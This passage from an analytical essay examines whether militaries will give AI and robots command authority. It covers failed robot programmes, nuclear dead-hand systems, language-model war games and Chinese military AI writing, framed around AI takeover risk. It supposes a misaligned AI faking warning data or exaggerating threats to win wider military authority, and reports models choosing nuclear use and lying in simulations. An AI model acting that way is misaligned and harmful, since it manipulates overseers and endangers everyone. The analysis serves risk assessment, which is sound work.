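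Gates cut the vehicles that carried people, and Keller, who edited a trade magazine, reported that the Army would emphasise uncrewed vehicles in what was left of the programme. The Army still missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin. Heidi Shyu, then its acquisition chief, said that reaching a third had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. Five years after the deadline, researchers told FedScoop that city streets still produced situations that the software had not been trained on, and that operators had to take over when it failed.

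### How a strike jet became a tanker

The goal for aircraft failed in a different way. In 2003 the Pentagon merged the Air Force's and Navy's research on uncrewed combat jets, but it ended the joint programme in 2006. Gertler (2015), in *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements*, explains that the Air Force then had to develop a new bomber and the Navy a drone for its aircraft carriers. POGO (2018), a watchdog group, says the Air Force was happy to get a crewed bomber. Some politicians were pushing for uncrewed systems instead. *Senators Love Robots* (2006) describes a Senate committee's proposal that the Pentagon certify, before developing any new crewed system, that an uncrewed one could not do the job.

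The Navy's X-47B demonstrator made seven autonomous carrier landings in 2013, all successful, according to Aerospace America. But the Navy was already lowering its ambitions for the aircraft it would buy afterwards. The idea in 2006 was a stealthy drone for attacks deep inside enemy territory, according to USNI News' *It's Official* (2016). In December 2012 the Pentagon's requirements council asked mainly for surveillance in lightly defended airspace, and an official blamed "fiscal realities".

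In 2016 the Navy dropped the strike role and chose an unmanned tanker to refuel its fighters in the air. The change cut development costs from about $3 billion to $2 billion, according to GAO figures in Roll Call's *GAO* (2016). The Navy was also short of fighters, as DefenceTalk's *UCLASS Becomes Unmanned Tanker As US Navy Offsets Fighter Shortfall* (2016) notes, and it was using some of those it had to refuel others. The tanker, the MQ-25, first flew in April 2026 and may enter service in 2029. The Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026) puts the whole programme at $19.4 billion for 76 aircraft.

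Cost was a real reason for this choice, but what a service decides it can't afford also reflects its priorities. The Navy gave the machine a supporting job and freed its pilots to fight, as one would expect if it were protecting pilots' roles. Two former Pentagon officials called the decision "strategic malpractice of the highest order". The Navy replied that it was the right use of the money, given the state of the technology. Both cost and a desire to protect pilots' roles may have influenced the decision, so the case is weak evidence of refusal.

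### Armed robots in Iraq and Syria

The clearest American case of refusal is SWORDS, a robot about a metre tall and armed with a machine gun. A soldier controlled it from a terminal. The Army was preparing to send 18 to fight in Iraq in the spring of 2005, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Only three arrived, in 2007. Their users had orders to keep them in fixed positions behind sandbags, and *Gun-toting robots* gives "involuntary movements" as one of the reasons.

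Gizmodo at first reported that the Army had recalled the robots after a gun moved without a command. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, denied the recall and told Gizmodo there had been only three such movements. A loose wire caused one, and a broken solder joint caused another. In the third, a motor burnt out and the robot slid backwards down a hill.

Robert Quinn, a Foster-Miller executive, said senior Army leaders were not comfortable sending the robots on combat missions. If a mobile weapon couldn't move, he asked in National Defense, "why not just put it on a tripod"? Quinn had robots to sell, but the orders to keep them stationary support his account. StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2007) reports that the officer who received the robots asked for twenty more, so he seems to have been keener than his superiors. The leaders' refusal was also quite limited, because a soldier would have fired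 the gun in any case and they never had to decide whether a machine could choose its own targets.

Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed vehicle the size of a small tank, failed mainly because its operators couldn't stay in contact with it. Its designers meant it to work up to 3 kilometres from its operator. In Syria it managed 300 to 500 metres among low buildings, according to Andrei Anisimov, a Russian defence ministry researcher whose findings appear in Bendett (2018), *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. The cannon could fire only when the vehicle stood still, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon had six delays and one complete failure. Russia still accepted the vehicle into service in 2019. According to Kohanets's *From Hype to Humiliation*,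 there has been no verified use of it in combat in Ukraine.

| Programme | Promise | Money | Result | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional goal for aircraft | A third of the deep-strike fleet uncrewed by 2010 | $100 million for early demonstrations, shared with the ground goal | Missed; the joint programme ended in 2006 | Unclear, possibly refusal |
| Congressional goal for ground vehicles | A third uncrewed by 2015 | Mostly through Future Combat Systems | Missed | Immature technology and cost |
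| Future Combat Systems | First brigade in 2015, fifteen by 2025 | $19.9 billion | Crewed vehicles cancelled in 2009 | Cost and immature technology |
| SWORDS | 18 robots fighting in Iraq in 2005 | $230,000 per robot | Three sent in 2007, kept behind sandbags | Refusal, after mechanical faults |
| X-47B and the strike drone meant to follow it | A stealthy strike aircraft for carriers | Over $1.4 billion on the demonstrator | Landings succeeded; the Navy chose a tanker | Cost, possibly with some refusal |
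| Uran-9 | Remote combat from 3 km | Unknown | Repeated loss of control in Syria | Communications and immature technology |

SWORDS is the only clear case of refusal, and the refusal came after the robot had shown faults. The record is therefore much better evidence that combat robots were hard to build than that officers guard their authority. The Uran-9 may even be evidence against the sceptics, since Bendett reports that its designers were working to make it more autonomous. Drone makers in Ukraine later did the same with their drones in response to jamming.

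### Forecasts that were too cautious

Other people expected too little of military technology. Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War* recalls that many observers of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan decided that advanced technology had little to offer against insurgents. But American forces went from no ground robots at the start of the Iraq invasion to about 12,000 by the end of 2008. The Army took in thousands of robots during this period but was reluctant to let three armed ones move about.

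Anisimov made a bolder error in 2018, when he expected, after the trials in Syria, that uncrewed systems would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Well before then, drones were destroying most of the targets Ukraine hit. He was reporting on ground vehicles, so it may be unfair to judge his forecast by what happened in the air. He also suggested that robots would do better on one-way missions against fixed positions, which is close to how most attack drones are now used.

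Congress had overlooked such weapons too. It defined uncrewed aircraft as ones that forces could recover and reuse, so a million cheap drones that explode on their targets would not have counted towards the goal. People who expected too much and people who expected too little both pictured robots replacing tanks and jets one for one.

The cautious forecasts have held up better for ground robots. Monthly missions by Ukraine's ground robots rose from 9,000 in March 2026 to more than 25,000 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. But in the units that use them most, about 19 tasks in 20 are supply or evacuation (Farr 2026, *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*). One armed robot reportedly held a position for 45 days in late 2025, but people controlled it remotely, and it needed maintenance and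 ammunition every 48 hours (Kirichenko 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*).

In November 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian lines with 28 armed robots and no soldiers, but Russian drones stopped them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Russia also uses ground robots in large numbers, though the counts conflict. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's own total since 2022 is only 3,213.

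A Ukrainian corps commander expects robots to take over up to a third of forward infantry roles soon, according to KATC's *Ukraine's ground robots now running 9,000 missions a month*. Congress chose the same fraction in 2000, but the commander can base his forecast on thousands of working robots.

### What is the base rate?

A simple way to turn a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the cases observed. The table has six programmes and no successes, so the next one would have a chance of:

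(0 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 12.5%

But the rows overlap. The ground goal covered the same vehicles as Future Combat Systems, and the X-47B grew out of the effort to build uncrewed strike aircraft. Counting four separate failures gives 1/6, or about 17%. The table also contains only failures, because its purpose is to explain them. Adding four cases of rapid adoption, such as the robots in Iraq, Ukraine's attack drones, its supply robots and the Pentagon's Maven software, raises the figure to (4 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 50%.

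The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which cases a forecaster considers similar. A figure of 17% may be about right for a robot tank, but a planning agent that issues orders to drones is more like Maven, which more than doubled its users in a year.

### Does the record carry over to software?

Most of the problems in the table would not stop a planning agent. It runs on a computer at headquarters, so it has no suspension to break and often has better communications than a vehicle among buildings. It could also direct drones that an army has already bought. Once its networks are ready, an army can copy a program to every headquarters in days, whereas the Navy will have waited at least 13 years between choosing a tanker and using one.

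Getting the networks ready can take much longer, because software that issues orders has to work with old radios, incompatible databases and the habits of several services. Software was among the problems of Future Combat Systems. The Pentagon took months to replace Claude on classified networks.

An embarrassing fault also delays software less than it delays robots. Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for SWORDS, thought one uncommanded movement might have set the programme back 10 to 20 years. Engineers had to repair such faults robot by robot, but they can send a software correction to every copy at once. Officers would take longer to trust the software again, though probably less time than after a fault that took years to fix.

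### How much should a forecaster still discount?

It helps to separate the chance that a system works from the chance that commanders then give it authority. Suppose officials predict that within three years software will assign missions across a whole command without human approval. For illustration, give commanders a 30% chance of allowing this if the system works. If the system has a 20% chance of working, as a combat robot might have had in 2005, the forecast has a 6% chance of coming true. If it has an 80% chance of working, the figure is 24%:

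0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

0.8 × 0.3 = 24%

The risk quadruples even though commanders are as cautious as before. A sceptic who relies on the old failures might miss this, because those failures kept the first number low but provided very little evidence about the second.

Forecasts about new combat machines still warrant strong skepticism. The Army sent only a sixth of the promised SWORDS robots, two years late. The MQ-25 will probably take 11 years from contract to service instead of seven, and Replicator reportedly fell far short of its target. Forecasts that software will spread to more users warrant much less skepticism.

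Of the discounts to apply to forecasts, the one for slow permission matters most for takeover and is the hardest to estimate. Patriot's automatic mode took 18 years to go from discouraged to default, while the Navy kept sailors closely involved with Aegis. These cases suggest that authority can lag well behind ability, but they are too few to give a reliable estimate of the delay. It could be shorter for planning software, since Maven has had an apparent success in the war with Iran, as Patriot did in the Gulf War.

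## Would any state automate nuclear retaliation?

Most of the robots that disappointed their backers were unreliable, so their failure doesn't show whether commanders would refuse a machine that worked. Nuclear retaliation is a better test of military caution. By 1985 the Soviet Union had a system that could order its missiles to fire after its leaders were dead, and it had to decide how much of that order to automate.

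### Why a state might want a dead hand

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by making its enemies expect retaliation. An enemy might hope to escape retaliation by first killing the few people who can order it. A "dead hand" is a system that would retaliate even if those people were killed.

Suppose a surprise attack on the capital has a 90% chance of killing the leaders before they can give the order, and that they will certainly give it if they survive. The attacker faces only a 10% chance of retaliation. If the state adds a dead hand that works 95% of the time, the chance rises to:

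0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 95.5%

Automating retaliation might also make the threat more believable, because nobody could talk a machine out of firing. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz that suggest this.

However, the system might fire by mistake. Suppose a dead hand cuts the chance of an enemy first strike during a crisis from 1% to 0.2%. It makes nuclear war less likely only if its chance of firing by mistake in that crisis is below 0.8%. Nobody can measure such a small chance for a system that has never been through a nuclear war.

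Automating retaliation would most benefit a state whose leaders and weapons are easy to destroy. Britain has little need to do it, because it keeps a missile submarine hidden at sea with a handwritten letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government is gone. States that can't afford such an arsenal might want a cheaper threat. Dubber and Lazar suggest that some could build a "cyber dead hand", which would attack an enemy's infrastructure if their leaders were killed or cut off.

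### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet system was called Perimeter. The journalist David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing partly on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear communications.

In a crisis, the leadership would switch on Perimeter, giving permission in advance for a launch. Sensors would then look for the flash, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and the system would check whether its links to the leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, the decision would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

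The United States kept rockets similar to Perimeter's from the 1960s until 1991, but only to pass on an order that an authorised person had already given. Perimeter differed because it could replace the leaders' final order with a set of conditions.

Accounts differ on how automatic the system was. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, brought it to wide attention in a 1993 newspaper article, "Russia's Doomsday Machine", which stressed how much would happen without the leaders once they had switched it on. Yarynich stressed that the rockets would not launch without the officers in the bunker. Hoffman reports that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version with no crew and rejected it.

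The disagreement is partly about how much the crew's role mattered. The officers could refuse to launch, which no machine would do. But they would be cut off underground, with instruments showing nuclear explosions and standing orders for exactly this situation. They had formal authority over the launch, but much of the effective authority probably lay with the sensors and with the leaders who had switched the system on.

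A dead hand deters only enemies who know about it, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. According to Yarynich, this was because Perimeter also restrained Soviet leaders. A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles and expects to die within minutes has a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait to see whether the warning was real, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Automating a late step in the launch process could therefore make leaders less likely to launch hastily.

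Perimeter is good evidence for the sceptics, because a state with a strong motive and most of the technology still left the last step to people. It also only followed a fixed rule, so it would have been of little use in a takeover. But the evidence is old. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders don't know how Russia has changed it since.

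### Giving the order to generals in advance

The United States answered the same fear with predelegation, which is advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and they could not reach the president in time. Kennedy and Johnson kept versions of these instructions. From 1961 to 1990 the Air Force also kept a general in the air at all times, in an aircraft from which he could command nuclear forces if headquarters on the ground were destroyed.

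Like a dead hand, predelegation allows a state to retaliate after its leaders are killed, but a human commander gives the order. A general might notice that only one missile had landed and suspect an accident, but his orders could still leave him little room to act on that suspicion. Until 1968, American instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing after an attack, even if only one of them had attacked. President Johnson's advisers thought this was dangerous, and he changed the instructions. A bad rule written in advance is therefore dangerous with human commanders too, though they can disobey it.

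The disadvantage of predelegation is that more people can start a nuclear war. A general may panic or exceed his orders. A dictator who fears a coup might prefer automation to predelegation, partly because he trusts a machine more than his own officers.

American practice now appears to be stricter. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes the president as the only person who decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It isn't publicly known whether any emergency instructions remain in case nobody in the line of succession can be reached.

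### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two specialists in nuclear deterrence, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed in the magazine War on the Rocks that the United States build a dead hand of its own. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In that time the armed forces must detect the missile, confirm the attack and brief the president, who must choose a response and get the order to the crews. Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave too little time for these steps. They considered better preparations for striking back after an attack, striking first on better intelligence, and putting rivals under similar time pressure. But they thought an automated system might be necessary.

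The proposed system would use AI to detect an attack and direct the response, but the response would follow "predetermined" decisions. The strongest argument for the proposal is that a president could choose the response in advance, after weeks of advice, instead of in a few minutes. But the president would be planning for hypothetical attacks, and the AI would still have to determine whether the real event matched one of them.

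Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's AI centre, rejected the idea within weeks. He said nobody was a stronger supporter of military AI than he was, but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. A simpler objection is that American submarines at sea would survive a first strike, so the hard problem is getting a valid order to them. The United States could ease that problem without having a machine make the decision, either through sturdier communications or by authorising commanders in advance to launch.

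Opponents of automation usually cite Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983. Satellite data indicated one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He doubted the warning because he thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

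The Petrov case is strong evidence against a system that would fire on a warning, which the time pressure in Lowther and McGiffin's argument seems to require. It is weaker evidence against a system like Perimeter, which would have waited for nuclear explosions, and none occurred. Petrov also had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. But his judgement mattered because he decided how to describe the evidence to the people with formal authority, a task that AI might perform in a modern warning system.

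There have also been false alarms in years other than 1983. NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) counts dozens of close calls since 1945 and warns that hackers could interfere with the systems that detect attacks. If retaliation were automated, hackers or a misaligned AI with similar skills could start a nuclear war by faking the data from those systems.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements, which leave much unspecified.

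| Commitment | Words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Who must decide, and how long before an attack |
| US defence law for fiscal year 2025 | "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | How far AI may shape the president's decision |
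| US report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" | How closely the human must check what AI produces |
| Russian report to the same conference, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (machine translation) | Whether a junior crew's judgement is enough |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" | Whether that person must approve each launch |

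A system like Perimeter might satisfy most of these promises, because leaders switched it on and officers launched its rockets. In its report, Russia also promises strict oversight by its highest leaders, which is hard to reconcile with a system meant to work after those leaders are dead. Russia may see no contradiction if they approve the conditions for launch beforehand.

Of these texts, American law is the hardest to reconcile with a dead hand. Under it, AI "should not compromise" the principle that people must carry out the president's decision, so a machine that launched on its own would conflict with the law even if the president had chosen the response in advance. But the law is a statement of policy and doesn't ban anything outright. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would ban AI from deciding to launch. The Arms Control Association points out that the draft would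 still let AI choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid.

The 2026 American report promises a human in the loop both when "informing" the president and when carrying out his decision. That promise could cover early warning, but it could also be met by a person who only reads a computer's conclusion to the president. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) notes that states have no shared definition of "human-in-the-loop" or "meaningful human control", so each state can decide for itself whether it is keeping such a promise.

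On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to turn these promises into a general demand. Its resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), called for human control over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, and urged nuclear-armed states to declare that AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which was not among the nine, must have abstained.

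A state could have voted against the resolution without planning to automate a launch. The resolution covers far more than the decision to fire, and a nuclear power may object on principle to other countries writing rules for its arsenal. Still, the votes suggest that nuclear powers prefer promises they can interpret themselves. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

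Only Israel and North Korea have not made such a promise, and North Korea's published policy comes closest to a dead hand. Under a law adopted in September 2022, its nuclear forces will strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers command of them. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the missiles or officers would follow orders given in advance. North Korea has the motive to automate retaliation that the logic of deterrence predicts, because it has a small arsenal and a single leader whom its enemies have openly discussed killing. But Kim Jong Un may consider loyal officers safer than a machine that could mistakenly start a war, which would probably end his rule.

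### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Perimeter followed rules that its designers could write down. A language model might assess an attack more flexibly, but its behaviour would be harder to predict. Researchers have tested language models in war games, with very different results.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries, while another model described the consequences of their actions. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, though Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were more common and nuclear attacks were rare.

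In Payne's study, three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They also announced their intentions, and could lie. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases happened because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

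No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a test without time pressure could have made it look much safer than it was.

The games were artificial. The models were playing to win, in some scenarios they were told that an opportunity might not come again, and one leader was given a risk-taking personality. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games and may account for some of the tactical nuclear use. Payne did not have people play the same games, so we can't tell from the results how much more aggressive the models were than human players.

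In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each resulting question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

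Part of the gap between 2% and 95% is a matter of counting. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so each involved about 31 choices. If every choice carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, and the choices were independent, the chance of at least one in a game would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%

The rest probably comes from the design of the games, in which each side responded to the other's threats and could see when it was losing. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. A state that tested its model with single questions could badly misjudge how the model would act in a long crisis.

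The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy. These results are limited because the models picked from a fixed list, nobody collected expert answers for comparison, and developers have since released newer models. But a dead hand has to do the same thing every time in the same conditions, so a fixed rule is a much better choice than any of these models.

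### Could a warning system settle the decision?

AI can influence a nuclear launch without having the authority to order one. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive a list of responses written by software and have little time to think of others. A president might never learn of an option the software left out, just as an officer using Maven might never learn of an aircraft it left out when ranking aircraft for an attack.

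Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees possible benefits from AI in planning and in predicting when equipment will fail. AI could also improve early warning, since more accurate sensors could prevent another false alarm like the one Petrov faced. But with fewer false alarms, officers might trust the system too much.

Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days. When an alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is:

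0.0000099 / (0.0000099 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

Officers who see a false alarm every few years have good reason to doubt the next one. If AI reduced false alarms to one in 100,000 days, or about one in 274 years, an alarm would still have only about a 50% chance of being real. But no officer on duty would have seen a false alarm from the system, so most would probably believe the next alarm. A real attack is more likely in a crisis, which would justify more trust, but a mistake would also be most dangerous then.

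The usual protection against false alarms is to use independent sensors. The United States looks for confirmation from both satellites and ground radar, which detect missiles in different ways, and Petrov relied partly on the absence of a radar signal. If one AI model interpreted both sources and gave officers a single probability of attack, one error in the model could affect both. Officers would keep formal control but would no longer see disagreements between sensors that might have made them hesitate. They could still see them if at least one source reached them without passing through the model.

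A misaligned model in that position could influence nuclear decisions without having launch codes. It could exaggerate a threat to persuade leaders to switch on a system like Perimeter, or play down a real threat. But since a nuclear war could destroy the model too, it would probably gain more by frightening leaders into giving it wider authority over conventional forces.

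## Does rivalry with China push both sides towards autonomous command?

Nuclear powers' promises about human control don't cover the drones, ships and aircraft that China and the United States would probably use in a war over Taiwan. Many people expect an arms race in these forces, with each side giving machines more authority because it fears the other will do so first. That argument depends on how much either side would gain by removing human approval and on what each believes about the other. China's armed forces write a great deal about AI, but they control which of those writings outsiders can read.

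### What is "intelligentized warfare"?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) divides its modernisation into three stages, according to Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, informatisation connects them and collects their data, and intelligentization then uses AI to manage the data, speed up decisions and automate weapons.

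Official Chinese texts make AI a priority but are vague about how much authority it would have. The State Council Information Office's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, says "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", in the English version quoted by War on the Rocks. This is a forecast about war in general and doesn't specify who would command. President Xi Jinping used the word "intelligentization" three times at the Communist Party's 2022 congress.

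The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defence University, went further. In *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) reads it as making this the dominant model of future conflict. But a textbook is weaker evidence than an order, and the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Unmasking the Devil in the Details* warns that the book's influence on PLA leaders is "almost impossible to gauge".

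### What do Chinese officers write about command?

Officers and military scholars discuss command more openly in PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) examined about 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed intelligentization, and 40 pointed to military decisions as a use for AI.

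Some of the writers expected AI to take over decisions in three phases. Commanders would first ask a language model about similar past wars. Later they would give it general guidance and let it write whole operational plans. In the last phase, AI would run everything from planning to combat, which would give it tasking authority. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* describes a similar ambition among PLA researchers for an eventual "command brain", though they expect AI command only in the distant future. Simulations would train troops who have never fought and produce data for the command brain.

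Most Chinese writers are more cautious and want humans to stay in command, especially at the strategic level, though with only limited human control over machines at the tactical level, according to *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* by CNA, an American research organisation. Many draw on Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. A PLA Daily article of 31 December 2024 called for AI to remain a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). The article also said commanders should plan and AI should execute under their oversight, according to Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). This arrangement might endanger civilians, but it would keep tasking authority with people.

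The newspaper has repeated this position more often as it has written more about AI. A keyword search of its articles in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) found that articles giving a human commander the final say rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI or uncrewed systems rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share with this assurance grew from 4.7% to 6.1%. But articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the assurance became only slightly more common among them. Because the commission controls the paper, the counts are evidence of what the commission is willing to commit to in public, not of how units behave.

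Researchers disagree about how seriously Chinese writers take the dangers of military AI. Takagi found warnings about weapons escaping control, unintended first strikes and wars that escalate faster than politicians can make decisions. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 PLA-related publications, and found little attention to uncontrolled AI or escalation. The samples differ in date and type, so both findings could be right.

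### What is the PLA trying to buy?

Tenders are better evidence of intentions than essays, because they show what the PLA is prepared to pay for. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne machines at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for help with allocating resources, setting military objectives and planning responses to major events.

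The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. The system would use DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA is also developing drone swarms that can identify targets and coordinate attacks on their own.

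A system that combined all these functions would come close to the planning agent that could make a takeover possible, but the PLA's requests don't show that it has a working one. Many of the contracts were small and gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and could not tell which products the PLA adopted. An earlier CSET study counted 2,857 contract awards to 1,560 organisations, 338 of which won more than one, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China’s Army to Rival the US*. Those figures show a broad effort, but not whether the suppliers completed the work or the PLA used it.

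The request for 80 aircraft isn't evidence that China is ahead either, because one user, with several people helping, had already controlled 174 vehicles at the American exercise in 2021.

Chinese scientists have let an AI system take supreme command in computer war games. Stephen Chen of the South China Morning Post reports that they built it at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College and modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws. He also writes that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces and that the system is confined to the laboratory. The experiment shows interest in machine command, but the PLA was still observing the ban.

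### Does Xi trust machines more than his generals?

China's military, the PLA, has a reason to give machines more authority because it doubts its own officers. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, describes war games and predictive models as the PLA's substitute for combat experience.

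Xi's purges have made the shortage worse. On 24 January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim notes that only one of the six officers Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 is left, and he has never commanded troops in the field. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the most important military posts have a permanent holder.

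The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the PLA should make China less willing to give AI command. Party leaders have good reason to fear any armed force they can't discipline, and the methods they use on generals, such as promotion, surveillance and arrest, don't work on software. But Lim found that PLA Daily defended human commanders in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Its usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. Lim warns that professional and political motives are hard to separate in the PLA, but the idea that party control keeps AI out of command is still mostly an inference.

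Party control could even favour the use of AI, because software that let Xi's staff direct units without relying on generals he distrusts might strengthen his hold on the army. The Party would then welcome software that seemed to be under Xi's control, while resisting any controlled by local commanders. If the software Xi's staff used were misaligned, few experienced officers would be able to question its plans.

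More likely, Chinese officers will keep formal authority but lose some actual control over decisions. A newly promoted officer whose superiors have disappeared may find it safer to follow the software than to overrule it and be wrong. The tenders for decision-support software are therefore concerning even though they leave people formally in charge.

Fear also damages the information that planning software needs. Lim argues that officers who have watched a purge will exaggerate their units' readiness, and new military regulations at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results". Software that relied on such reports might send a brigade that cannot fight. Targeting systems are less vulnerable because they rely mainly on sensors. Bad data would therefore limit the use of planning agents more than that of autonomous weapons, unless leaders failed to notice how bad the agents'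 plans were.

PLA Daily has published about 340 articles on AI and data since 2018, and Lim found none that linked the purges to bad data. But Liu Zhen, also of the South China Morning Post, reports that the PLA newspaper has warned about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to confirm what their users already believe. A leader could end up hearing what he wants to hear from both his officers and his software.

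### The race as a game

Game theory can test whether rivalry alone would make both sides drop human approval. Suppose China and the United States both use AI to plan and fight, and each chooses only whether people must approve the AI's orders. If both keep approval, each scores 0. If one side drops it alone, that side gains 3 from acting faster and the slower side loses 6, because the harm from losing a war may exceed the benefit of winning one. If both drop it, neither is faster, so speed doesn't change either score. Any side that drops approval also loses points for the accidents that result.

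If accidents cost 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American score first:

| | China keeps approval | China drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **US drops approval** | 2, −6 | −1, −1 |

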